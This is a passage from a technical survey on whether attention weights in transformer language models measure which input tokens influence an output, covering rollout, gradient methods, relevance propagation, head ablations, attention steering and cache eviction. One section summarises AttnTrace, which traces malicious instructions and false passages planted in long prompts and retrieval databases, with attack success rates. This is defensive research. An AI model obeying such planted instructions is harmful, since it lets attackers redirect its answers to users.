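Removing a single head is a mild test because other heads may compensate. Sok and colleagues also pruned many heads at once, starting with those that had the highest sink scores and leaving the first and last layers intact. The table shows accuracy before and after pruning, with the pruning ratio for the multiple-choice average in brackets. The ratio for GSM8K was always 12.5%.

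| Model | Multiple-choice average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 → 0.641 (12.5%) | 0.392 → 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.716 → 0.694 (25%) | 0.715 → 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 → 0.631 (25%) | 0.491 → 0.445 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 → 0.643 (12.5%) | 0.861 → 0.317 |

On both measures, pruning by sink score preserved more accuracy than two other methods, one that selects components by the size of their weights and one that uses weights and activations together. This supports using attention weights to measure which heads matter. The advantage was less consistent on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where the method using weights and activations did better for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The sink score would also stop being useful in models whose softmax has a separate outlet for unused attention, because that attention would no longer collect on the first token.

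The multiple-choice results make the pruned heads look more dispensable than they are. Qwen3-4B lost less than one point on the multiple-choice average but kept only 37% of its accuracy on GSM8K, where it has to write out a solution and an early mistake can spoil the rest. The drop may also occur because Sok and colleagues computed the sink scores on MMLU questions, and a head that attends mostly to the first token there may attend to other tokens in a calculation. This is consistent with Fesser and colleagues' account of no-ops, in which the same head can suppress its output for some inputs and do useful work on others.

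## From attention in many layers to the influence of an input token

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so it computes 1,024 attention weights for every pair of positions. To estimate how much an input token influenced an answer, an analyst has to reduce these weights to one number, and the obvious way is to average them. The average has the same faults as a single weight and a new one, because after the first layer a position no longer represents only the word at that position.

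### What a position holds in a late layer

Earlier heads have already moved information from other tokens into a position by the time a late head attends to it. In "the key to the cabinets", the position of "cabinets" may hold information about "key" after the early layers. If a late head gives that position a large weight, the head may be moving information about "key", but a heat map of its weights will shade "cabinets".

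Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a small model. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and it reached an accuracy of 0.96. Its positions could attend in both directions, and a classifier read the answer from a special token. They measured influence with blank-out, a version of leave-one-out that replaces each word in turn with a token for unknown words. The special token's attention weights had a rank correlation with the blank-out scores of 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in the next four, and 0.29 in the last. The weights in the higher layers were also nearly uniform, perhaps because the vectors there had mixed so much that they all carried similar information.

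Averaging attention weights over layers can miss an input token's influence. Suppose that in layer 1 the second of three positions attends only to the first, and the third attends only to itself. In layer 2 the third position attends only to the second. The third position now has information about the first token by way of the second, but its average weight on the first token is zero. This is because the average includes only direct attention between the two positions, while influence can also travel through other positions from layer to layer.

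Averaging over heads is also a problem because it ignores how much each head contributes to the output. A head that puts 98% of its weight on an attention sink and outputs almost nothing counts as much as a head that supplies the answer.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's first repair, attention rollout, follows the paths. They average the heads of each layer $\ell$ into one matrix $W_\ell$, whose row $i$ contains the weights that position $i$ gives to the others. Since each position also keeps its own residual stream, they mix in the identity matrix $I$, and then multiply the layers together:

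$$A_\ell = \tfrac12 W_\ell + \tfrac12 I , \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1 .$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ adds up all paths from input token $j$ to position $i$, giving each path the product of its weights.

Take two tokens and two layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) in both layers. The second token's row is (0.6, 0.4) in the first layer and (0.2, 0.8) in the second. With half of each layer's output coming from the residual stream, the second rows become (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9), and

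$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.37 & 0.63 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The last layer gives the first token a weight of only 0.20, but its rollout score is 0.37. The last layer contributes 0.10 directly, and the other $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ comes through the second position, which already contained information about the first token.

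Attention flow, the second repair, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token to the position of interest. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first token gets $0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$ and the second gets 0.7. The scores add up to more than one because the method calculates each token's flow separately.

Both methods agreed with other measures of influence better than raw attention did. The table gives rank correlations for the last layer, first in the verb model and then in DistilBERT, which Abnar and Zuidema used to classify sentiment.

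| Score | Verb model, blank-out | Verb model, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The gain in the verb model is large, but raw attention in the first layer already had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out scores. Rollout therefore did about as well as raw attention in that layer, where each position still represents a word. In DistilBERT, all three scores were nearly uncorrelated with the gradients.

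Rollout only corrects for the paths that information takes through the layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Rollout also assumes that the residual stream contributes half of the result at each layer, but a head with a tiny output changes the stream by far less than the other half. Rollout gives the same scores whatever the model predicts, so it can't explain why the model chose "is" over "are". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states change.

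Abnar and Zuidema warn of a further problem in models that read from left to right. The first token attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If a later position gives the first token a weight of 0.2 in each of 32 layers, it keeps $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%, and rollout assigns the other 97% to the first token. With a sink weight of 0.98, the same happens in five layers. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to.

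Tests on generative models support this concern. *AtMan* (2023) introduces a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, and compares it with an adapted version of rollout. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan. Attention flow took too much compute to run on large language models.

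In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) compared raw attention and rollout with leave-one-out on prompts that asked for a biography based on a list of facts. The sentence with the most attention in the last layer was among the top two by leave-one-out in 43% of cases. Rollout's top sentence was among them in 12% of cases, about what a random choice would achieve among 15 sentences, the typical length of their prompts. The comparison needs some caution, because simple string matching got a perfect score against leave-one-out and every other internal method, even though these methods often disagreed with one another. Still, the results give no sign that rollout improves on raw attention in a current decoder.

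### Weighting attention by its gradient

The next repair makes the score depend on the output. Hila Chefer and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average over heads. They then accumulate the results from the first layer to the last:

$$\bar A_\ell = \frac1H \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\!\big(0,\; W_{\ell h} \odot \nabla W_{\ell h}\big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A_\ell R ,$$

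where $R$ starts as the identity matrix, $H$ is the number of heads and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry.

The gradient restores more than it may seem to. If $g$ is the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to a head's output vector, then

$$a_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}} = a_{ij}\, (g \cdot W_O v_j) .$$

The product therefore includes the length and direction of the value vector, and $g$ includes the effect of all later layers, though only to a first approximation. A head whose output later layers do not use gets a score near zero, and two candidate answers get different maps.

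In Liu and colleagues' violation test, multiplying attention weights by the gradient removed most of raw attention's errors. Multiplying them by the length of the value vector left errors about as common as with raw attention, because a length, like an attention weight, can't be negative. On transformers, the version that accumulates over layers did better than the product for the last layer alone. The last-layer product's error rate was 14 percentage points higher on transformers than in shallower models.

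Chefer and colleagues discard negative products, so their scores can't show that a token counted against the answer. Their method also still averages over heads. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) tries to improve on this averaging by identifying important heads and masking the contribution of the rest.

### Zeroing the value vectors

Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues use a small intervention in place of a gradient. Their method, value zeroing, sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in all heads of a layer, keeps the attention weights as they were, and recomputes that layer's output at position $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

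$$s_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(x_i^{\setminus j},\, x_i\big) .$$

The value-zeroing score accounts for the value vector, which attention weights leave out. It also accounts for the residual stream and the feed-forward part, because the comparison is made at the end of the layer. An attention sink whose value vector is close to zero gets a score close to zero. Rollout can then combine the scores of successive layers. Mohebbi and colleagues found value zeroing more faithful than raw attention in an evaluation that included blank-out.

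Value zeroing measures how far a vector moves, but that movement may not affect the answer. It also misses influence through the key, which was the main way the first token had an effect in the three-token example.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output logit and divides it among the inputs of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed, then divides those shares among the inputs of the layer before, and so on down to the tokens. The total stays the same at every step. In a linear network, the tokens' shares equal their leave-one-out scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers didn't pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks. Newer versions do, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that one backward pass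 with modified gradients can compute them.

The difficult step is attention, where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Consider one coordinate of a head's output, $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, with relevance $R_o$. CP-LRP, the simpler version, treats the weights as constants and gives everything to the value vectors:

$$R_{v_j} = \frac{a_j v_j}{o}\, R_o .$$

In the three-token example, this reproduces each token's contribution to the logit. AttnLRP instead gives half of each share to $v_j$ and half to $a_j$, and passes the $a_j$ half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. It therefore includes the one route that value zeroing and CP-LRP both leave out.

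You et al. show that because AttnLRP splits relevance in half at each product, its scores can depend on the order of multiplication, which has no effect on the output. Let $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, AttnLRP gives them a relevance of 6 each and gives the third 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out with zeros gives every input 24 in both networks.

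The softmax rule has its own errors. If all scores before the softmax are equal, the weights are uniform by default, and the rule can spread relevance over tokens that had no effect. It also relies on a local approximation, so it can miss the large change when a token is removed.

You and colleagues compared the two versions on BERT classifiers for film reviews. AttnLRP does better on tests that delete or insert many words in ranked order, but CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in early ones. CP-LRP's closer agreement with leave-one-out is surprising, since removing a word changes the attention weights. It suggests that leaving out the route through the keys can do less harm than approximating it badly. Liu and colleagues also tested an older, partial form of LRP that scores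 only attention heads, and it generally made more errors than attention times gradient.

### Finding injected text in a long prompt

A prompt to a current model may contain thousands of words of search results or documents, and users often want to know which passage led to an answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for attacks in which someone plants text in the prompt. The planted text may be an instruction, such as to give a particular wrong answer, or false information that supports that answer.

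As a baseline, they append the model's response to the prompt, run the model once, and average the attention from the response to a passage over all layers, heads and tokens. They identify two problems with this average. Within a passage, a few tokens such as periods get most of the attention, and the rest is mostly noise. And when several passages support the same answer, they share the attention, so each looks less important.

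The sharing follows from the softmax. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, they get equal weights, and none can exceed $1/m$. Wang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for keys that are merely similar. They also confirmed the effect by experiment. As they planted more false passages in a prompt of fixed length, the largest weight on any planted token fell.

AttnTrace corrects both problems. In each passage, it averages the attention on only the $K = 5$ tokens that receive the most. It also draws a random 40% of the passages, scores those, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. With five planted passages, a draw contains two on average, so attention is split among fewer of them.

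The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. For three datasets, Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction five times into prompts that averaged more than 10,000 words. For the other three, they added five false passages per question to a database and retrieved 50 passages for each question. Every method selected five passages. The table gives precision, the share of those five that the attacker had planted, and the running time on MuSiQue.

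| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 192.1 |
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM (search by perturbation) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 403.7 |
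| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 21.7 |

Even the plain average did far better than leave-one-out in the table, which measures whether a method finds what the attacker planted, not how much each passage affected the output. The five passages are redundant, so removing any one of them has little effect, and leave-one-out is right to give each a low score. The result therefore doesn't show that attention measures influence better than an intervention does.

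A better test of influence is to remove the five passages that AttnTrace selects and run the model again. In a version of the MuSiQue experiment with three insertions, the attack succeeded in 77% of cases before removal and 1% afterwards. With false passages on NQ, the success rate fell from 49% to 4%. So the selected passages, as a group, caused the wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues also attacked models whose attention weights they couldn't read, including GPT-5, and used Llama's attention to find the passages. Removing these passages lowered the success rate against GPT-5 on MuSiQue from 60% to zero. Llama's weights must have picked out passages that would push many models towards the same answer, since they can't be a faithful account of GPT-5's computation. This is useful for investigating an attack but is weaker evidence about any one model.

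Wang and colleagues also suspect that periods collect information about their sentence. Their results fit this, since precision was highest with $K$ between 5 and 10 and fell as they averaged over more tokens.

### Learning how much each head counts

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, dropped the assumption that all heads count equally. Their method, AT2, scores a passage $s$ by

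$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s) ,$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to the passage's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ come from ablations. For each training example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random sets of passages and recorded how probable the original response still was. They then fitted one coefficient per head so that the scores would predict these probabilities. A new example needs no ablations, only the attention weights.

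One of their examples shows why this can help. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the length of a player's field goals, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to the distances 27, 21 and 25, which the answer mentioned. Two other heads gave high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. Suppose that a useful head gives passage A a weight of 0.6 and passage B 0.1, and a useless one gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks B first, at 0.45 to 0.35, but a coefficient of 1 for the useful head and 0 for the useless one ranks A first, at 0.6 to 0.1.

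Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on attributing answers to a supplied text and to the model's own intermediate reasoning. In one test, they removed random sets of passages and checked whether the summed scores predicted the order of the effects. They report that AT2 did about as well as methods that run many ablations for every example, including where the plain average was quite inaccurate, and was several times faster. Removing the low-scoring parts of a text also improved answers on HotpotQA.

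This is probably the strongest evidence for attention weights as a measure of influence. The coefficients were fitted using ablation, so good predictions on the training examples would prove little, but they also predicted well on new text. The weights must therefore carry information about influence that the plain average loses. A fixed coefficient can stand in for the missing value vector if what a head moves has roughly the same effect on the response each time, which is plausible for a head that copies relevant words.

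A heat map of attention may not reflect how much each input token influenced the output. Ablations are needed to determine which heads to count. The scores are also additive, so they can't show that either of two passages would be enough on its own to produce the answer.

The coefficients also don't always transfer. When Wang and colleagues ran AT2 with its default settings, its precision was well above that of the plain average on the three datasets with inserted instructions (0.87, 0.86 and 0.95), but well below it on the three with false passages (0.66, 0.66 and 0.60). They suggest that the important heads differ between tasks and that AT2 suffers from shared attention too. A developer who uses fitted coefficients on a new kind of text should check them against some ablations on that text.

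### Influence through generated text

When a model reasons before answering, the prompt can also influence the answer indirectly, through the text the model generates. Suppose the final sentence of an answer depends 80% on an earlier generated sentence and 20% on the second sentence of the prompt. The earlier generated sentence depends 90% on the prompt's first sentence and 10% on its second. A method that measures only direct influence from the prompt attributes all of it to the second sentence. Including the indirect influence gives the first sentence $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and the second $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$.

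Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turned this into a method called CAGE. It takes scores from any attribution method, sets negative ones to zero, and rescales the scores for each generated token or sentence to sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1} .$$

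This method is close to rollout, but it traces influence through generated text instead of layers. It has the same weakness of treating influence as shares that can add up but never cancel. Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's computation. In their tests, keeping negative scores made the results worse.

The CAGE experiments used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The tasks were arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, multi-step questions (MorehopQA), and listing facts from a prompt. For each of five base methods, the experiments compared CAGE with adding up the direct scores. The metric is the area under the deletion curve for prompt sentences, where lower is better. The table shows the change from direct scores to CAGE on MorehopQA.

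| Base method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 → 0.412 | 0.395 → 0.361 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 → 0.418 | 0.383 → 0.369 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time | 0.341 → 0.307 | 0.305 → 0.230 |

CAGE was better in every such comparison for these two models, and in every one on the arithmetic problems. But even with CAGE, the attention-based scores were worse than direct scores from replacing single sentences. On the arithmetic problems, Walker and Ewetz also measured how many of the relevant sentences got roughly an equal share of the credit. For the attention-based scores, this rose from 0.518 to 0.621 in the smaller Llama model but hardly changed in the larger one.

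Walker and Ewetz's main results can also be used to check what attention adds. In seven of the eight combinations of model and task, CAGE had a lower area with integrated gradients alone than with attention times integrated gradients, though most of the differences were small. Integrated gradients already reflect the whole computation, including the attention weights, so multiplying by attention counts those weights twice.

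## Whether changing attention changes what a language model does

The scores above combine attention weights to estimate influence. A more direct approach is to change the attention inside a running model and see what happens to the output. Researchers have done this in three ways. Cutting a link stops one position from attending to another in certain layers. Shifting attention raises the weights on some tokens and lowers them on the rest. Deleting a token's stored key and value stops every later position from attending to it. The results seem to conflict, partly because these interventions test different things.

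### What each intervention changes

Consider one head, and let $F$ be a group of tokens that together receive a share $A$ of its attention. Let $c_F$ be the weighted average of what these tokens would each add to the output at full weight, and $c_R$ the same average for the rest. The head's output is then $o = A c_F + (1-A)\,c_R$. If we change the share to $A'$ and keep the proportions within each group, the output changes by

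$$o' - o = (A' - A)\,(c_F - c_R).$$

Cutting the links to $F$ sets $A'$ to zero. Adding a constant $B$ to the scores of these tokens before the softmax gives

$$A' = \frac{A e^{B}}{1 - A + A e^{B}} .$$

Suppose that $A$ is 0.20, $c_F$ is 2 and $c_R$ is 1, so the output is 1.20. Cutting the links lowers the output to 1.00, while raising $A$ by 20%, to 0.24, increases it only to 1.24. A 20% increase is therefore a much weaker intervention than a cut, and neither changes the output if $c_F$ and $c_R$ are equal.

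A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. For a single query, deleting a token from the cache has the same effect as blocking the query's attention to that token. But *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) points out that an attention weight measures how much one query reads an entry, whereas a permanent deletion must not harm any later prediction. Positions that attended to the token before its deletion also retain information from it.

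### Cutting links in factual recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked attention between token positions to find out how a model completes sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Their method, attention knockout, sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer, so the attention weight becomes zero. They applied it to about 1,200 sentences that GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly, and to a similar number for GPT-J (6 billion).

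Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject.

Geva and colleagues also checked whether the attention layers' outputs gave the model's final answer. In GPT-2, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the sentences. The rate fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. It was 44.4% when the last position could attend only to itself and the last token of the subject, and zero when that position could attend only to the first token of the text.

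Information can reach the last position in layers before the blocked one, so cutting links in a single layer might miss a route that matters. To reduce this problem, Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Cutting a link also raises the weights on the remaining tokens, which may cause some of the damage. Geva and colleagues describe zeroing value vectors as having the same blocking effect, but zeroing leaves the other weights unchanged, and the two methods gave very different outputs in the earlier three-token example.

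These results are strong evidence that information about the subject travels along particular attention links. They are weaker evidence about attention weights, because Geva and colleagues chose the links by the words' roles in the sentence, not by the size of the weights. A link with a weight of 0.05 could have been as necessary as one with a weight of 0.50.

The layers that contribute most to adding facts at the subject's position also differ between models. In GPT-2, they were early feed-forward layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers in models based on Qwen.

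### Masking retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are a better test of attention weights, because researchers identify these heads by their weights. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that it could answer only by repeating the sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's words that the model generates while the head's largest weight is on that same word in the text, averaged over about 600 tests. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

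Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's performance on new needle tests below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. Models often repeated part of the needle when only the strongest heads were masked, and tended to invent an answer when more were masked. In a Mistral model, masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. It also hurt the model's written step-by-step reasoning, but had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

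*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses attention scores only to pick candidate heads for ablation, and as a control it removes the same number of random heads from each layer. The choice of heads also depends on the scoring method. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), masking the selected heads also made recall collapse, but the heads selected by two methods overlapped by only 22% for a Qwen model and 47% for an OLMo model. These heads have at least some practical use. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) masks them to generate worse answers, then improves a model's handling of long texts by training it on the contrast with its normal answers.

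Wu and colleagues' score depends on more than attention, because the attended word must also be the one that the model generates. This works when the model copies the answer but not when it has to infer it. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) used questions that may share no words with the relevant passage, so the model has to find the passage by its meaning. In their example, the answer is the name "Yuki", but a head can help produce it while attending to "Eiffel Tower". They scored each head by its direct effect on the answer's logit from the relevant passage, minus its direct effect from an equal length of other text.

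They then replaced the queries of the 50 top heads with an average query, so that these heads could no longer select tokens based on a specific query. The table shows how closely Qwen3-8B's answers then matched the correct ones, measured by ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score between 0 and 1.

| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads ablated | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score from copying tests | 0.292 |
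| Retrieval score from the inference questions | 0.337 |
| Attention to the relevant passage, compared with other text | 0.148 |
| Direct effect from the relevant passage, compared with other text | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Selecting heads by attention to the passage alone gave most of the advantage over the retrieval score, since removing those heads was already very damaging. Including the value vectors helped further on three of the six models and made little difference on two. On Gemma-3-27B, selecting by attention alone was more damaging, with a ROUGE-L of 0.118 after 20 ablations, compared with 0.369 when the vectors were included. Attention weights therefore contain a good deal of information about which heads a task needs, but they are less reliable across models than a score that includes what the heads pass on.

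A large direct effect is not enough either. Gema and colleagues ablated heads that added just as much to the answer's logit but took that contribution from other parts of the text, and the score hardly changed. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about several images, supports combining the two kinds of evidence. The researchers ranked heads by their attention to the relevant image, and separately by how well a small trained network could identify that image from the head's output. The two lists of 100 heads had only 35 to 47 in common, and ablating heads that appeared on both lists did the most consistent damage.

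### Shifting attention towards function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation would help models use earlier context. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer. The largest constant raised attention to them by 16% to 24% in the models they checked. They found no significant benefit in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and harm in Llama-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, the change helped slightly at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and hurt slightly at longer distances, so the net effect was about zero.

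Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without determining it, and that function words matter through the information in their hidden states. The evidence for this is weak. The models have at most 3.2 billion parameters, and each Llama result comes from two random seeds. In the larger Llama model, the smallest constant, 0.1, did the most harm, which looks more like noise than an effect of added attention. They also confirmed the shift only for tokens five positions back, not at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where the lack of benefit matters most.

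The size of the shift is puzzling. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's term in the softmax by $e^2$, or about 7.4. By the formula for $A'$, function words must already have held about 80% of the attention in a single head for their share to rise by only a fifth. The baseline reported for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, is also the average for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may have included other words. The outcome measure is unclear too. The effects are given in percentage points of "degradation", which the paper's methods section defines as the fall in attention with distance. If that is the measure here, the experiment shows little about the model's predictions.

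A separate test measured how often each model ranked the right name above three others after reading four made-up facts. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, the success rates were 10.0% for GPT-2, 58.5% for Llama-3.2-1B and 84.0% for OPT-1.3B. Attention at this distance had fallen by 91.8% in GPT-2, 89.7% in Llama and 81.7% in OPT, so the models whose attention fell less succeeded more often. This is the order attention would predict, though three models are too few to establish a relationship. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless take the success rates as evidence against attention as a predictor.

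Their most interesting result is that inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed later predictions less than inserting random words. A new comma gets its own hidden state, which can collect information from the text before it, whereas an attention bias only changes how much the model reads from existing states. The result fits their explanation, but the random words were inserted at random positions, so the placement of the commas may account for part of the difference.

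### Steering attention towards instructions

The same kind of intervention can change behaviour when it targets other tokens. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant $B$ to the scores of all tokens in an instruction, again in every head and layer. They tested this method, InstABoost, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15 tasks, such as expressing an emotion, adopting a persona or answering truthfully. It matched or outperformed giving the instruction alone, adding vectors to the hidden states, and two earlier ways of steering attention.

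One of the earlier methods, PASTA, reduces attention to everything outside the instruction, but only in selected heads. The other, SpotLight, raises attention to the instruction only when the instruction's share of attention, $\psi$, is below a target. It does this by adding $\log(\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi)$ to the scores. In an example from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), the model had to use the word "blue" and avoid discussing investments. It did both with a target of 0.1, but its reply became incoherent when the target was extreme.

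Guardieiro and colleagues attribute both the benefit and the harm to competition for attention between the instruction and the rest of the prompt. A larger $B$ makes the instruction harder to override, but it also takes attention from details the model needs for its answer. They tested this on a small model trained to apply logical rules. As $B$ rose, a disruptive text had to be repeated more times before the model lost a fact or failed to apply a rule. Without disruptive text, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% as $B$ rose from 0 to 2.5.

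The formula at the start of this section suggests why instructions and function words could give different results. An instruction contains a request that the rest of the prompt doesn't, so $c_F$ and $c_R$ can be far apart. The average comma or preposition may contribute about the same as the words around it, so $c_F$ and $c_R$ may be close. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the experiments also differ in models and outcomes.

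Steering shows that attention can strongly affect behaviour, but not that the original weights measured the instruction's influence. A model may fail to follow an instruction because another part of the prompt contradicts it, and extra attention to the instruction can overcome the contradiction even if low attention did not cause the failure.

### Deleting tokens from the cache

The key-value cache grows with the length of the text, so developers save memory by deleting, or evicting, the tokens that seem least important. Many methods use attention to choose which tokens to evict. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most total attention from all queries, while SnapKV counts only attention from queries near the end of the prompt. *Compactor* (2025) notes that SnapKV's approach works especially well if these last tokens include the user's question. These methods rely on the prediction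 that evicting tokens that have received little attention so far will have little effect on the model's output.

Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, compared SnapKV with several alternatives. One, CAOTE, ranks tokens by how much their removal would change the attention layer's output, a measure that takes the value vectors into account. The paper's own method estimates the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, and on RULER, which tests retrieval from texts of 16,000 tokens. With the full cache, the model scored 47.3 on LongBench and 75.0 on RULER.

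| Share of cache removed | LongBench: SnapKV | LongBench: CAOTE | LongBench: own method | RULER: SnapKV | RULER: CAOTE | RULER: own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45.2 | 46.2 | 47.0 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 73.8 |
| 50% | 43.4 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| 75% | 38.2 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 66.3 |
| 90% | 29.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 | 28.8 | 40.6 | 52.5 |

Attention is good enough to choose the first quarter of the cache to delete, but it becomes a poor guide when only a few tokens can stay, especially in retrieval tasks. The success at 25% is modest evidence, because a long text contains many tokens that almost any sensible rule could drop. A comparison with StreamingLLM, which keeps the first and most recent tokens regardless of content, is more informative. Kang and Yoo (2026), in *When to Evict, Not What to Keep*, limited each head of Llama-3.1-8B to 128 tokens. SnapKV scored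 42.2 on LongBench and StreamingLLM 36.5, while the full cache scored 46.2 in their setup. With 32 tokens, SnapKV's lead shrank to 2.4 points.

CAOTE's advantage over SnapKV suggests that including the value vector helps. It is less clear that the vector's length, or norm, is the right thing to add. *AhaKV* (2025) combines accumulated attention with squared norms, but first smooths the norms over neighbouring tokens because their abrupt variation would break up the retained text. *Compactor* scales every score it compares by value norms, so its comparisons don't isolate the norms' effect.

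The algebra gives a reason to doubt that a token's attention weight times the norm of its vector measures the effect of removing it. *DropKV* (2026) scores a token by how much a head's output changes when only that token is removed. As with removing a hidden state in Serrano and Smith's classifiers, the change depends on the token's weight and on how far its vector is from the head's output, so removing a token with a long vector has no effect if that vector equals the output. An attention sink has a vector close to zero, so multiplying its weight by the norm gives it a low score, although removing it can greatly increase the contribution of all the other tokens. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) multiplies the same change by $W_O$ to measure the effect on the residual stream.

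### A necessary route and a measure of how much

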